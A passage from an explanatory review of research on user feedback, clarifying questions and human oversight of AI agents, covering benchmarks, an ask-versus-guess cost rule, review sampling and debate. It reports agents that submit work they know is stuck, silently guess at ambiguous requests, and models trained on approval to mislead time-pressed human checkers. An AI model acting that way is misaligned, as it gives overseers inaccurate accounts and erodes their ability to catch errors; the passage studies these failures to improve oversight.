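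The researchers also used 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. For both sets, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

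| Errors | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row. (The paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, which would make the gain 32 points rather than 35.) Even telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed, by about 3 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

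The judge's 54.6% is surprisingly low because the judge could recognise planted errors in easier conditions. It chose the original answer over the faulty version, which differed little apart from the planted error, at least 96% of the time. It could also confirm that a revision had fixed an error when it had the user's correction. But the two revisions differed in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge favoured polished style over corrected content. A developer who relied on this comparison could conclude that user feedback was nearly useless.

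The researchers suspected that models are bad at judging what they can't improve. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers in which the better one was known and neither was its own. The pairs came from cases where Qwen3-8B had fixed a planted error only with feedback. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same error without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

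This supports the suspicion, but some errors are subtle, which would make them harder for any model to fix or notice. The judge was still right in nearly three-quarters of the harder cases. The result is best read as a warning that an evaluator's accuracy on errors its generator can fix will overstate its accuracy on the rest.

The results from real conversations are less reliable. On planted errors, the automatic verdicts about which revisions had worked agreed well with human annotation (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On real feedback, kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% in the table depends on labels that people often disagreed with.

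The researchers also removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question. For instance, they would drop a remark from someone who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A model classified about half of the real feedback as too specific. The study is therefore good evidence that users can point out errors, but it doesn't measure how much models learn from users about their individual wishes.

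### Asking before acting

Feedback comes after the mistake, which is too late if the mistake was deleting evidence. An agent can ask a question before it acts. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking helps, using 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software with no further contact. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

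| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Request and answers to the agent's questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the success lost to missing information. But the agents stopped asking too early. Across nine models, the client had on average fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agent decided it was ready to build. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, failed 33 of the 100 tasks.

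Real clients would probably be less helpful than the simulated one, which knew all the requirements and was always available. Another model also checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about half of those were wrong.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made it harder for agents to detect that they needed to ask. They introduced three to five gaps into each database and programming task, such as a request to count "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". Many gaps became apparent only after the agent started exploring. When given all the missing information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, it solved under 40%, the best result of the four models. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than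 about 12%.

The researchers scored the questions by recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of questions that concerned a real gap. They combined these as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it asked 50 questions and found four of five gaps, it would have 80% recall but 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. The success rates are low partly because each task required the agent to close every gap. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four 13% of the time, if the chances were independent.

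OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude often noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds of tasks it hadn't trained on.

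Other recent tests also find that models ask too little. On the information-seeking tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 24% were about something the user had left out. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, includes some details the agent could infer from the user's history and others that only the user could supply. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply. When agents don't ask, they usually guess. *ClarEval* (2026) found that the most common failure in single-exchange tasks was to pick a likely meaning without telling the user, for example by taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting incomplete rows.

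The timing of questions matters too. When Li and colleagues let agents keep asking questions while they wrote code, success fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. They suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with new answers. But when Trinh and colleagues had Claude ask its questions without exploring the database, it found only 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Both results would be consistent with agents doing best when they explore first, then ask, then build. In SWE-Clar, agents could inspect the files before they began coding.

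### The price of a question

Questions take up people's time, so an agent that asks about everything may be slower than doing the work by hand. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose 30% of administrators want to keep former employees' accounts, and deleting them by mistake creates 50 hours of work. Deleting the accounts without asking then creates 15 hours of work on average, so the agent should ask, even if the question takes two minutes. If the agent is equally unsure about the colour of a button that takes a minute to change, guessing adds 18 seconds of work on average, so it should choose a colour and carry on.

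An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that, for a single task in its model, an optimal strategy is for the agent to search until it has failed a certain number of times and then send its question. The agent can keep searching while it waits for the person to become available.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) treats the user's attention as a budget for the whole task. It doesn't measure the burden by the number of questions alone, because one difficult question can demand more than several easy ones. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as the number of questions increased. Models also differ in whether they ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) studied long tasks with details removed. In trials where the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in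 38%, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

### When users don't yet know what they want

Users can't always answer a clarifying question. Someone designing a poster, for example, may not know what she wants until she has seen a few versions. Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Instruments*, built image-generation tools for this situation. The tools show several interpretations of an unclear request side by side, and turn parts of the request into objects that the user can move, change and reuse.

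In one example, Emma wants a picture that expresses the serenity she feels outdoors. She generates a bird but doesn't like the style. She drags the picture into a container that produces the same bird in several styles, picks a simple drawing, and puts it into another container to see different kinds of bird in that style. She never has to describe the style in words. Her choices give the system evidence about her intent that she couldn't have supplied at the start.

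Twelve people tried the tools, and the researchers report how they reacted rather than a measured improvement in the results. Pictures are also an easy case, because making another one takes little effort and a bad one does no harm. For the deletion script, a similar tool could group the accounts by type and show the administrator examples from each group before deleting anything. Seeing a former employee's name might remind her of the legal hold. But she can only react to what the tool shows her, so if it put all inactive accounts in one group, she might approve deleting them all.

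### Receiving an answer and using it

A system that receives the right information may still fail to use it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. Extended reasoning didn't remove the problem.

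The researchers had another model classify the remaining errors of the two versions of Claude. Depending on the task, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to Claude's failure to follow clear and accurate feedback. The paper calls this "resistance", which may be too strong a word, since a student can understand where a proof went wrong and still be unable to finish it. Inability explains the multiple-choice results less well. A model that ruled out each rejected option would soon reach the right one, but the models often returned to one or two options they had already been told were wrong. The researchers found no explanation in the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the length of the reasoning required.

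In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the fairly simple task of writing text that met exact conditions, such as a word count or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, a program listed every condition the text still broke and, for length, how many words to add or remove. The models had eight chances to revise.

Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The weaker models' first drafts don't fully explain the difference, because large gaps remained when several small models revised the same drafts. In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt made one small model 42 percentage points more likely to escape such a repeat, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points.

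Using complete feedback on simple, checkable conditions is therefore close to a solved problem for the best current models. Software requirements are harder. In SWE-Clar, models' explanations were wrong for 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Models could also explain a requirement correctly and then write code that broke it. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, wrote that badly formed data should cause an error and that a valid but empty history should give an empty result. Its program then converted one kind of badly formed data into a valid empty list, so the error never appeared. A test caught this, but a developer who checked only the model's explanation would have missed it.

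### The limits of people as evaluators

People are the best source of evidence about their own intent, but they may not judge a system's work reliably. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had hoped to check the automated comparisons by hand but found this too difficult because the answers were long, the important differences were small, and no annotator knew enough about all the subjects. Even on simpler checks, the annotators couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new errors.

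People also disagree, as METR's software maintainers did with their own projects' earlier decisions. They overlook omissions and can be persuaded. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval made models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no more likely to answer correctly.

People also give less reliable answers when they are tired, and, as in the off-switch game, less reliable answers make asking less useful. An administrator who has approved forty harmless requests may barely read the next one. Once her answer is as likely to be wrong as the agent's own guess, asking her doesn't help, however serious the mistake would be. An agent that asks too often can therefore get less useful answers to its important questions.

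People can't check everything either. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 33 hours. Suppose ten of the actions are harmful and a person reviews 50 at random. She has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Random checks are good for finding common faults, but finding rare and serious ones requires some way of choosing which actions she reviews.

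### Debate between models

One proposal for doing this is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, *AI Safety via Debate*, 2018). The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The judge couldn't check a thousand-line script in a few minutes, but she could check one debater's claim that line 212 compares dates as text.

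The best-known experiment is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues. Two models that had read a story argued over a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between their answers. Compared with no debate, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped the judges find the truth. This is encouraging because a single persuasive model can easily mislead people.

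However, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. A larger study from Google DeepMind, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), used only models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as maths, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and stronger debaters could be better at both exposing false claims and defending them.

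Debate also requires one of the debaters to know what is wrong. If both miss the same flaw, the one arguing against the script will attack something else, and the judge may reasonably side with the defender. This is a serious concern because models from different companies repeat many of one another's mistakes.

A debate about intent would have a different limit. One debater could argue that "inactive accounts" plainly includes former employees' accounts, and the other that companies often have to keep such records. If the administrator were the judge, she might remember the legal hold on hearing this, and could say what she wanted. A model judging in her place would have to rely on what most administrators want.
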